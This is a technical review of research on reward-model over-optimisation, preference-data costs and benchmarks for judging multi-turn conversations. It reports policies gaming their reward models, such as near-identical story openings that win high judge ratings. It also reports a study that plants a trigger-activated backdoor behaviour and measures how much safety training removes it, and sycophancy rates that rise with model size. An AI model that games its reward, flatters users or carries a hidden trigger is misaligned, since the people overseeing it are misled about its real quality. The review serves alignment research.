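The KL penalty did not improve the trade-off either. It changed how far the policy moved but not the gold score at any given distance, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also calculated, but did not test, the effect of stopping k times to retrain the reward model on fresh judgements. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the gold score at distance d rises by β × d × log k.

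The curves measure agreement with the gold model, not how well the outputs satisfy people. The gold and proxy models share an architecture and may make the same errors, and the experiment leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes DPO and related methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Experiments with DPO can't separate the effects of reward-model size and policy size, because one network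 serves as both.

A policy could reach the peak sooner in a long conversation, because KL divergence adds up over turns. At a divergence of 5 per turn, it would reach the peak in the invented example after four turns. These single-reply experiments don't test whether scores for whole conversations follow the same curve.

### A larger policy with the same reward model

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested much larger policies from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. With a 32B reward model (B stands for billion parameters), the average gain from preference training on three tests of mathematics, programming and science fell from 4.4 per cent for a 9B policy to 1.9 per cent for a 200B policy. The gain also shrank with policy size when they used a 200B reward model.

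Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling, but a smaller gain doesn't mean that training is less reliable. The larger policy already answers more questions correctly, and its remaining errors may be harder for a reward model to recognise. The result agrees with the 2022 experiment, in which the larger policy also gained less but did not over-optimise more.

A larger reward model helped modestly. The 9B policy averaged 50.7 on five tests before reinforcement learning. Training with PPO or GRPO, using four or sixteen sampled replies per prompt, raised the average to 52.0 to 53.1 with a 9B reward model and 53.5 to 53.9 with a 32B one. Using the same reward models to pick the best of several replies gave much larger gains. The reward models could often identify a better reply, but the trained policy produced such replies only part of the time.

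On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality in Chinese, the policy trained with the 9B reward model did better than the one trained with the larger reward model. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model had learned more of the noise in people's choices. About 60 per cent of their training data was mathematics and code, for which the reward model learned from labels of right and wrong answers as well as from preferences. The AlignBench result matters for dialogue because most conversations resemble the chat test more than a maths test.

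The reward rose steadily as the policy trained on over 200,000 prompts, but test results improved fast at first and then almost stopped. Increasing the number of replies sampled per prompt from one to four helped more than increasing it from four to sixteen.

### Which preferences become easier to predict?

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models with 1.5B to 72B parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counting the answer with more net votes as the better one. They then measured how well the models predicted other kinds of preference.

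On tests with deliberately flawed replies, such as a well-written answer that contains a factual error or misses the question, the loss fell as a power law with more training data at every model size. On questions with a known right answer, only the largest model improved on all six test sets. The 1.5B model didn't improve on any, and the 7B model improved slightly on two but got worse on harder ones.

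No such improvement appeared for subjective preferences. These tests used judgements from trained annotators, GPT-4, and visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models' replies is better. More forum data didn't lower the loss at any model size, and the 72B model did about as well as the 7B one.

Wang and colleagues think style is part of the explanation. Early in training, a model picked the answer people preferred in 82 per cent of pairs when it was the longer one, but in only 57 per cent when it was the shorter one. With more data and larger models, the predictions depended less on length and formatting. GPT-4 and visitors to Chatbot Arena still seemed to favour long, heavily formatted replies, so a model that had stopped relying on length scored worse on tests based on their judgements. After a correction for length, lists, headings and bold text, the 72B model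 beat the 7B one on the two sets of human judgements, although more forum data still didn't help.

Further training on about 800,000 ordinary comparisons reduced the difference between kinds of preference but did not remove it. With the style correction, the 7B model then predicted 66.8 per cent of the Chatbot Arena votes and the 72B model 68.9 per cent. On a test of mathematical answers, the 7B model scored 80.4 and the 72B model 86.2. People disagree about which reply is better, so a model of any size may not be able to predict individual votes much more accurately than these models did.

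*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the task the reward model trains on. Its method, POLAR, first trains the model to recognise which two of three replies came from the same policy. This needs no human judgements, so the training data can be very large. The model then learns from a smaller set of human rankings. In use, it scores a reply by comparing it with a reference answer, which ordinary reward models don't have.

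Loss on the recognition task followed a clear power law in five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters:

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

Here N is the number of parameters, and a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 9 per cent lower. This law describes how well a model distinguishes between policies, not how well it predicts what people prefer. The two finished reward models, with 1.8B and 7B parameters, predicted preferences about equally well but differed as training signals. The table shows average scores on 20 benchmarks.

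| Policy | Before training | With POLAR-1.8B | With POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

The larger reward model was better in all four cases, but the difference was large only for Llama. For the two Qwen policies, the finding that larger policies gain less held clearly only with POLAR-1.8B, where the 7B policy gained 5.4 points and the 32B policy 4.1. Both gained about 6 points with POLAR-7B. A good enough reward signal may therefore keep gains from shrinking as policies get larger, although POLAR is an unusual case because it uses reference answers.

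Dou and colleagues also skipped the recognition stage and trained reward models only on the human rankings. These models predicted preferences competitively, but the policies trained with them were clearly worse. The usual measure of a reward model, its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, did not reflect a difference that mattered in training.

### Judges that reason before they answer

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports a larger experiment that found the same gap between accuracy and training value. It tested *generative reward models*, which write their verdicts as text, either immediately or after reasoning about the two replies. The experiment compared both kinds in creative writing, where no program can check the result. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

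They followed the gold-model design of 2022 with some changes:

1. A 32B model learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories which story had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs and served as the reference, giving its verdicts without reasoning.
2. The reference labelled a further set of about 21,800 story pairs. Judges of 0.6B to 14B learned from these labels. Answer-only judges learned by imitation, while reasoning judges learned through GRPO, with a reward for reaching the right verdict.
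3. Each judge then trained a policy of 0.6B to 8B through online DPO. The policy kept writing new pairs of stories, the judge compared each pair in both orders, and training skipped pairs on which its two verdicts cancelled out.
4. Every ten steps, for about 460 steps, the researchers saved sample stories. The reference compared them, and the results gave each version of the policy an Elo rating, as in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons.

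The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size on the fixed set of human-written stories. GRPO raised the 4B reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent. However, policies trained with reasoning judges usually reached lower ratings. The table gives the difference between the best ratings that policies reached with each kind of judge. A positive number means that the rating was higher with the answer-only judge.

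| Policy | Judge | Difference in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval excludes zero. The average difference was 126 points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. More accurate versions of the same judge didn't always train better policies either. A 4B reasoning judge saved after 250 steps of its own training, when it was 79.2 per cent accurate, trained a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, which was 82.3 per cent accurate.

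Larger judges helped even when they were already bigger than the policy. A 4B policy's peak rating rose from 1,488 with a 4B answer-only judge to 1,719 with a 14B one. Reasoning judges improved less steadily with size, and the 8B reasoning judge slightly outperformed the 14B one.

Larger policies also reached higher ratings, but under a 4B reasoning judge they peaked sooner. The 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of the run. In a separate set of comparisons, the 4B policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 502. By then, the reference rated it below a policy trained with an unmodified reasoning judge, which had reached 542.

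This seems to differ from the 2022 result, in which larger and smaller policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The two findings may be compatible, because the 2026 peaks are given in training steps and a larger policy could have moved further per step. The KL records from the 2026 runs are too smoothed and incomplete to show whether it did. If a developer chooses a stopping point for a small policy, it may be too late for a large one.

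Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy helped in these runs. With an answer-only judge, reducing DPO's β, which sets the strength of this penalty, from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from about 370 to over 1,100. The stronger penalty seems to have kept the policy from changing enough to benefit much from the judge.

It remains unclear why accurate judges can be poor trainers. The fixed test uses stories written by people, while training uses stories written by a policy that keeps changing. Two judges with the same error rate can also push a policy in different directions if they make mistakes on different pairs. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that GRPO rewards a correct verdict even if the reasoning behind it is poor, and that such reasoning may fail on unfamiliar stories.

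The paper gives several reasons not to conclude that reasoning makes judges worse. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. The reference is an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. A different, larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from two settings and chose those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. Each setting had only one training run, and no people rated the final stories.

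A high rating also didn't guarantee good or varied writing. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94 per cent of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The reference rated these stories highly because it compared only two at a time, which couldn't show that nearly all of them started alike.

The broader finding, that a reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons doesn't determine its value in training, has better support than the ranking of the two judge types. Dou and colleagues also found this using a different kind of reward model, different tasks, and standard benchmarks instead of a learned reference.

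### Does the work of correcting a model grow with its size?

Canale examines how much training is needed to reduce a model's failure rate to a fixed level, and whether this amount grows faster than the model. The amount is modelled as B = a · N^α, where N is the model's size and each kind of failure has its own exponent α. An exponent below 1 means that the training required grows more slowly than the model. Canale's analysis plans were published before the results were examined, which prevents a favourable method from being chosen afterwards.

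The first study used existing data on text classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters, trained to resist adversarial attacks. The computation needed to bring the attack success rate below 10 per cent grew as model size to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much.

The second study corrected Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B by training small sets of added weights. The exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated dispositions, such as a wish for power. For sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user expresses), it was 0.89, but this estimate is too uncertain to show whether the work of correction grows more slowly than model size.

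The favourable results depend partly on the smallest models. For models of 7B and above, the exponent for false answers rises to 0.63, and estimates for the largest models are close to 1. Larger models also began with fewer false answers. When the target was to halve each model's starting rate, the exponent over the full range was 0.57 and no longer clearly below 1.

These results show that a failure can become more common as models get larger without becoming much harder to correct. Before any correction, agreement with the user's stated view rose from 61 per cent in the smallest model to 96 per cent in the largest, yet the 14B and 32B models needed fewer training examples to fix it than most smaller ones. However, the models learned from corrected answers to two-choice questions, not from preference training, and nobody tested whether the corrections held in free conversation.

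In five models of 0.5B to 14B parameters, Canale planted a behaviour that appeared only after a trigger phrase. When half of the safety training examples contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When none did, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

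## How many human judgements are needed, and what do they cost?

At 2026 prices, one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and Meta collected over a million of them for a single model. Most published comparisons come from conversations of three or four turns. Longer conversations take more reading to judge. The benefit of adding comparisons shrinks quickly as a collection grows.

### What developers have collected

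In 2022, Bai and colleagues gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for red-teaming. Early in the project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80 per cent of the data. In 2023, Meta's *Llama 2* report listed more than 1.4 million comparisons.

The newer open collections are much smaller. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains about 40,000 comparisons covering general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) contains judgements of conversations that mix text and images.

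| Collection | Comparisons | Turns per conversation | What annotators judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2022) | about 162,000 | 3.0 | two replies at each turn |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | two replies |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | 40,476 | 3.5 in the history | two versions of the last reply |
| InterMT (2025) | 32,459 | five or more in 42% of conversations | single turns and whole conversations |

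Conversations have barely more turns than they did in 2022, but much more text. The average example (the conversation history plus one reply) had 252 tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness data, 799 in Llama 2's data, and 1,042 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), where conversations averaged 3.8 turns.

The number of comparisons also understates the work behind some collections. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had three to five people judge each HelpSteer3 pair, so its 40,476 comparisons took at least 121,000 judgements, drawn from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators. For each pair, they kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. They report very high agreement between annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but calculated it after this filtering.

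Neither of the 2025 collections contains conversations between a person and the model being judged. For HelpSteer3, the NVIDIA team took user messages from real chats, removed ChatGPT's replies and had other models write new ones, so a user's second message may respond to a ChatGPT reply that is no longer there. For InterMT, Chen and colleagues had language models write both sides of the conversation, starting from 15,604 opening questions, and people judged the results.

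### What a comparison costs

Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) gives a similar figure, $1.30 to $1.55, by dividing the cost of an earlier collection by its number of samples. The latter figure covers only the annotators' pay, not recruitment, software or checking.

Such prices are plausible given how long annotators take. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long replies to a difficult question took 419 seconds on average. InterMT's 30 full-time annotators earned an estimated $8.56 to $10.23 an hour. At that rate, seven minutes of work costs $1.00 to $1.19 in wages, and specialists in programming or science cost more.

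At $1 to $10 per comparison, a collection as large as Meta's would cost $1.4 million to $14 million. A small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 over six weeks, according to Lambert. That would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons, though often not all of them are usable. *Lecture 8*, Lambert's 2026 lecture on preference data, describes contracts in which the buyer throws out much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. Vendors also have limited capacity and favour well-known customers with large budgets.

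Annotators can sometimes give more information in nearly the same time. In the experiment with text spans, they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, which increased the time from 419 to 455 seconds. A language model then wrote an improved version of each disliked passage. Each session yielded about ten training pairs instead of one, although nine of them were partly synthetic.

A developer also can't buy all the comparisons at once. Meta collected them weekly to keep its reward model accurate on the latest policy's replies. New pairs become harder to judge as the policy improves, because both replies are good. *Llama 2* reports that its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81 per cent of pairs where they rated one reply significantly better, but on only 55 per cent where they rated the difference negligible. A later batch may therefore cost as much as an earlier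 one but improve the reward model less.

### Why long conversations cost more

The cost of judging a conversation depends on how developers divide up the reading. Suppose a conversation has ten turns of 200 words each, counting the user's message and one reply. (Annotators also read a rejected reply wherever they compare two, which this example leaves out.)

- One annotator chats with the model and picks a reply at each turn. This person reads about 2,000 words and makes ten judgements.
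- Ten annotators each judge a different turn. The first reads 200 words, the second 400 and the tenth 2,000, because each needs the whole history. Together they read 11,000 words for the same ten judgements.
- One annotator compares two complete conversations. This takes 4,000 words and yields one judgement.

| Method | Words per judgement, 10 turns | Words per judgement, 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
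| One annotator judges every turn | 200 | 200 |
| A new annotator for each turn | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Comparison of whole conversations | 4,000 | 8,000 |

The first method is by far the cheapest, and both Anthropic and Meta used it. It also suits the task, since the person who writes the next message has to read the reply anyway and knows what they wanted. But ten judgements from one person in one conversation are less varied than ten judgements from ten people. The annotator also has to think of and write the user's messages, work that the word counts leave out.

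HelpSteer3 comes closer to the second method, because each annotator reads a history and judges only its last reply. The average history has 2,638 characters and the two replies have 3,390 together, so 44 per cent of the reading is history. The share was 19 per cent in HelpSteer2, its predecessor. The NVIDIA team capped histories at 2,000 words, which limits the reading per judgement but excludes the longest conversations.

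In this example, comparing whole conversations takes 20 times as much reading per judgement as comparing single turns. A developer could use 400,000 words of reading to get either 2,000 judgements of single turns or 100 of whole conversations. The extra reading may still be worthwhile, because only judgements of whole conversations reflect how an early reply affected the rest of the conversation.

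### How much can more comparisons improve a policy?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a ceiling on what a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is the average true quality of the trained policy's replies minus that of the starting policy's. M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget, σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible replies, and p is the probability that a given reply suits a given prompt. Here p represents how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. The logarithm is natural.

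The formula describes a simplified setting with a large pool of possible replies. The quality R of each reply is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with mean μ. A developer picks M pairs of replies, and an annotator marks the better reply in each. The policy then receives a new prompt and chooses one of the replies that suit it. The starting policy's choices don't depend on quality, so their average quality is μ.

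The first half of the proof concerns the KL budget. A standard inequality in information theory limits how much the average of any quantity f can change when one probability distribution replaces another:

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the old policy)

Let f be t(R − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the old policy R is normally distributed, so the logarithm on the right is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing everything by t gives:

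gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so we can pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. The limit is then σ√(2K).

The second half concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies. The policy has no information about any of the others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy can find the highest-quality suitable reply among the ones that annotators compared, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. Let Z be the amount by which the best one exceeds μ, or zero if none does. The exponential of a maximum can't be larger than the sum of the exponentials, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2), which is no more than (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

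gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the effective limit.

The ceiling is close to what a policy can achieve. Aouad and colleagues prove this by taking about √(2M) replies and comparing every pair, which ranks them completely. For example, 10,000 comparisons are enough to rank 141 replies. For a fixed p, and with large M and K, the gain is at least the ceiling divided by √2. The same bound holds when annotators make random Bradley–Terry errors, because each reply takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

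With an ample KL budget, the ceilings are as follows, in units of σ:

| Overlap p | 10,000 comparisons | 1,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 5.39 |
| 0.01 | 3.26 | 4.45 |
| 0.0001 | 1.48 | 3.26 |

If every reply suits every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 1 million raises the ceiling of 4.45 by only 21 per cent. At $1 each, the additional comparisons would cost $990,000. Doubling the ceiling would take about 80 quadrillion comparisons.

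Extra data helps much more when the overlap is small. When p is 0.0001, the same hundredfold increase more than doubles the ceiling. Long conversations may be closer to this case, because two histories rarely match and we may learn little about one from a judgement about the other. But nobody has measured p for conversations, and it is a simplification even for single replies.

The formula also suggests setting the KL budget, K, to about log(1 + 2pM), where the two limits are equal. A smaller budget doesn't make full use of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. With p at 1, K is about 10 for 10,000 comparisons and 14.5 for a million. If the same rule applied to whole conversations, a budget of 14.5 would allow a divergence of only about 1.5 per turn over ten turns.

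### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70B reward model in place of human annotators, following the gold-model design of 2022. They took 1,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena and had a 4B model write 600 replies to each. The gold model then compared 300 pairs per prompt, giving 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons.

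Each proxy then picked the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. The team recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached and checked which curve best described how that score rose with M. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Proxy | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
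| 4B | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment gives strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, since the curves for √M and M fit much worse. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, and the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M. For the smallest proxy, the difference between them was not statistically significant, and log M fitted slightly better when the team randomly changed a third of the labels. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better in the tests without label errors.

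Each curve also had two adjustable constants, so the fit tests how the gain rises with M, not the height of the ceiling. The results may also not carry over to real preference data, because the team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, while human annotators usually judge only a few replies per prompt. All the prompts were first turns, and no human judged the replies. The proxies only selected or reweighted existing replies, so the experiment didn't train a policy.

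Earlier results with human judgements fit the general pattern. The accuracy of Anthropic's preference models rose with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and Meta's reward models were still improving when the company stopped collecting data. With logarithmic growth, more comparisons keep improving accuracy, but each equal gain costs many times more than the last.

### Fresh comparisons may do better

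The proof assumes that the developer picks all the pairs without knowing anything about the quality of the replies. On-policy collection violates this assumption because, after a first round of training, the policy generates new replies that resemble the earlier winners, and annotators compare those. The later pairs are therefore of higher average quality.

In the simplified world, each reply's quality is also independent of the others', so learning that one reply is good reveals nothing about a slightly different one. Real reward models generalise from one reply to similar ones, and a second round of collection depends on this. The ceiling therefore applies to one large batch of comparisons and doesn't rule out a larger gain from spreading the same number over several rounds. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

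Anthropic's experience suggests that fresh data helps. Over about five weeks, Bai and colleagues collected 22,000 comparisons with models they retrained roughly weekly. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained with this additional data. The annotators had probably also improved at the task by then, but a further experiment that held the amount of data constant supported the result.

### AI labels as a cheaper substitute

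Lambert puts the price of an AI-generated preference label at less than one cent. *Human or Synthetic?* gives $0.010 per pair for helpfulness and $0.019 for summaries, covering both writing and judging the replies. By its estimates, human data costs roughly 70 to 150 times as much. At one cent each, the 990,000 additional comparisons in the earlier example would cost $9,900.

AI labels are not always this cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares costs per example for a different task, marking the opinions expressed in a text. A model running on the researchers' own hardware cost at most $0.0025. GPT-5.2 Pro, a top commercial model, cost about $0.36, and three crowdworkers together cost £0.41.

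Long conversations add little to the price of an AI label if the judge is a cheap model. Two conversations of 2,000 words each come to roughly 5,300 tokens. Reading them would cost about a tenth of a cent at the upper price for the self-hosted model and 11 cents at GPT-5.2 Pro's price, plus the cost of any reasoning the judge writes. The main question is therefore whether AI judges choose as people would.

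People don't always agree with one another either. On about 320 of Anthropic's comparisons, its researchers and crowdworkers chose the same reply only about 63 per cent of the time. Lambert describes human labels as noisy but with little bias, and AI labels as having little noise but more bias. Noise averages out over many labels, but bias doesn't. If five annotators each pick the better reply 65 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 76 per cent of the time. Asking a judge model five times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time, and training the reward model on more of its labels reinforces the bias. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues covers random errors but not shared ones.

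The NVIDIA team points out that GPT-4, as a judge, prefers its own replies and those of models trained to imitate it. GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, well below the best models trained on human judgements. Even this score may be too high, because GPT-4 helped decide some of the benchmark's right answers. The team also took the continued hiring of human specialists by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025 as a sign that human data was still valuable.

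InterMT provides some of the limited direct evidence on multi-turn conversations. Its annotators scored individual turns on qualities such as coherence with the context, and whole conversations on qualities such as completeness. AI judges agreed with the annotators about 60 per cent of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations.

A separate benchmark from the same project supports the claim that whole conversations are harder for AI judges, but only when the judges give scores. Six models' scores correlated with human scores at about 0.21 for single turns and 0.15 for whole conversations, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When the models instead had to choose the better of two, they agreed with people in 50 to 55 per cent of cases for both single turns and whole conversations, which is close to chance. Asking the models to explain their reasoning made little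 difference.

Chen and colleagues advise against replacing human annotators until AI feedback has been shown to be reliable. Their results come from 2024 and 2025 models, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and from conversations with about five images each. Current AI judges may do considerably better on text-only conversations.

AI labels can also be useful without closely matching human choices. Graf and colleagues improved replies late in a conversation by treating a strong model's answer as better than a weak one's, with no new human judgements. This works for a small model that can still learn much from a stronger one, but the developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy.

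Another way to save money is to train a judge on a limited number of human judgements and let it label the rest. Chen and colleagues trained one on InterMT that agreed with people 75 per cent of the time, more often than most of the commercial models they tested. Judges trained on the first few turns of a conversation also became better at predicting people's preferences in later turns, although the benefit shrank for turns further ahead. Annotators may therefore not need to judge every turn of a long conversation.

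## Can a reward model judge a whole conversation?

Researchers test a reward model either by checking whether it picks the better of two recorded conversations or by training a policy against it and measuring whether the policy's conversations improve. The experiments with single replies showed that a good result on recorded data doesn't guarantee a good result in training.

### What pairs with the same history leave out

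Most multi-turn comparisons consist of two conversations with the same history and different last replies. To see what a reward model can learn from them, we can write its score as the sum of two parts, one for the history h and one for how well the reply y follows it:

r(h, y) = f(h) + g(h, y)

Bradley–Terry training uses only the difference between two scores. For replies A and B to the same history h, this difference is g(h, A) − g(h, B), because f(h), the part of the score that depends only on the history, cancels. These comparisons can still train a reward model to penalise a last reply that contradicts an earlier one or ignores an instruction, but they give no direct information about f. The model needs f to distinguish a conversation that went wrong at turn three from one that didn't, or to detect that ten replies in a row began the same way.

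Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, tried to fill this gap with synthetic pairs of conversations that differ at several turns. They started from Skywork, a preference dataset that consists mostly of single-turn pairs and pairs that differ only in the last turn. They produced each new pair as follows:

1. They took a Skywork conversation and cut it off after a randomly chosen turn.
2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro continued two copies of it for up to five turns, writing both the user's messages and the assistant's replies.
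3. In the good copy, the assistant simply answered the user. In the bad copy, a hidden prompt told it to make up a related but different request and answer that one well.
4. They left the made-up request out of the transcript, so the bad copy contained fluent replies that missed the point. A user who asked how to freeze soup might get good advice on reheating it.

This gave about 31,000 pairs, which they added to 73,000 from Skywork. They trained two reward models from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one on the combined data and one on Skywork alone.

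For the multi-turn test, Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in conversations that began with 1,000 existing prompts. At each of three turns, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and a reward model chose one to continue the conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations and preferred those guided by the reward model with the extra training data. That model's lead generally grew with the number of candidates. On RewardBench, which consists mainly of single-turn comparisons, the extra data raised accuracy from 85.7 to 87.2 per cent. Most of this gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6 to 82.5 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 91.9 to 91.6 per cent.

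Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the additional training data, simulated the user in the multi-turn test and judged the outcome. The reward model may have learned Gemini's preferences instead of people's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulators and the judge may be biased.

The multi-turn test also does not measure the ability the extra data was meant to teach. The candidates at each turn share a history, so f(h) cancels again and the reward model never compares two different conversations. The bad replies in the training data are also easy to recognise without the earlier turns, because each one fails to answer the message just before it. The reward model may have improved at detecting irrelevant answers without learning much about memory or consistency.

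Both reward models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, so the one with less data went through it about 2.2 times and the other about 1.5 times. Overfitting could explain some of the disadvantage of the model with less data.

### Benchmarks from 2026

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether 21 general-purpose language models could compare whole conversations. For each pair, GPT-5.5 separately wrote two conversations about the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. One conversation contains a single flaw in a single turn. The flaw is one of seven kinds, including a contradiction, a forgotten instruction and an invented answer. The same difficulty comes up in the better conversation, but the assistant handles it properly, so the user's questions alone don't reveal which conversation is flawed. A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation,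 the flawed turn and the kind of flaw.

Elo ratings ranged from 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The weakest judges named evasiveness as the flaw far too often, whatever the real flaw was. Tang and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 in four ways, but none made it as accurate as its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

They found that judges ranked much higher on tests they had generated themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked second on the conversations it had written and seventh when Opus 4.7 wrote them instead. Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. A similar bias could have affected the *MUSIC* results, since Gemini was both writer and judge.

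*RankJudge* excludes judges with additional training for the task, so it doesn't test ordinary preference models. Every flaw is also in a single turn, so it can't show whether a judge detects problems that only exist across turns, such as repetition.

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests trained reward models using 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy with six sessions each. But the reward model reads summaries of the earlier sessions followed by the latest messages, and the two options it compares differ only in the counsellor's next reply. The preferred reply comes from the original case. A language model wrote the other one, with instructions to include a subtle fault such as not listening to the client.

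The best reward model, with 8 billion parameters, chose correctly in 86.5 per cent of pairs. When it had to rank the original reply above four faulty ones, it succeeded in 67.0 per cent of cases. Zhou and colleagues take such drops as a sign that accuracy on pairs overstates how well reward models would do in practice. Some drop is unavoidable, though, because the model has four chances to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, it would succeed only 56 per cent of the time. All 16 models did better than this calculation predicts, so the lower scores don't indicate an additional weakness.

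Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a high rank on *PRMB* predicts useful choices. They let each reward model pick the best of 16 new replies and measured how similar its picks were to a counsellor's reply. The models' ranking by similarity had a correlation of 0.70 with their *PRMB* ranking and 0.63 with their ranking on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. Similarity to one reference reply is a rough measure of good counselling, so this small difference is weak evidence that *PRMB* is the better predictor.

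### How far do people agree?

A reward model can't match people's choices perfectly if people disagree with one another. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators chose which dialogue in each of 175 pairs the user would find more satisfying. They agreed 47 per cent of the time when ties counted as an answer, and 65 per cent when ties were left out. With ties left out, two judge models agreed with the annotators 76 per cent of the time on average.

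A judge can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other because people's choices contain random errors. Suppose each annotator picks the better dialogue with probability q and their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is about 0.65 when q is 0.77. A perfect judge would match one annotator only 77 per cent of the time, and less if some pairs are harder than others. Under this simple model, the two judges were already close to that limit.

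Experts don't necessarily agree more. In *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), four psychologists rated 60 simulated therapy conversations. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 between psychologists. Ignoring ties, two psychologists would order 56 to 69 per cent of conversation pairs the same way. A judge model agreed with individual psychologists about as well, with a τ of 0.16 to 0.42.

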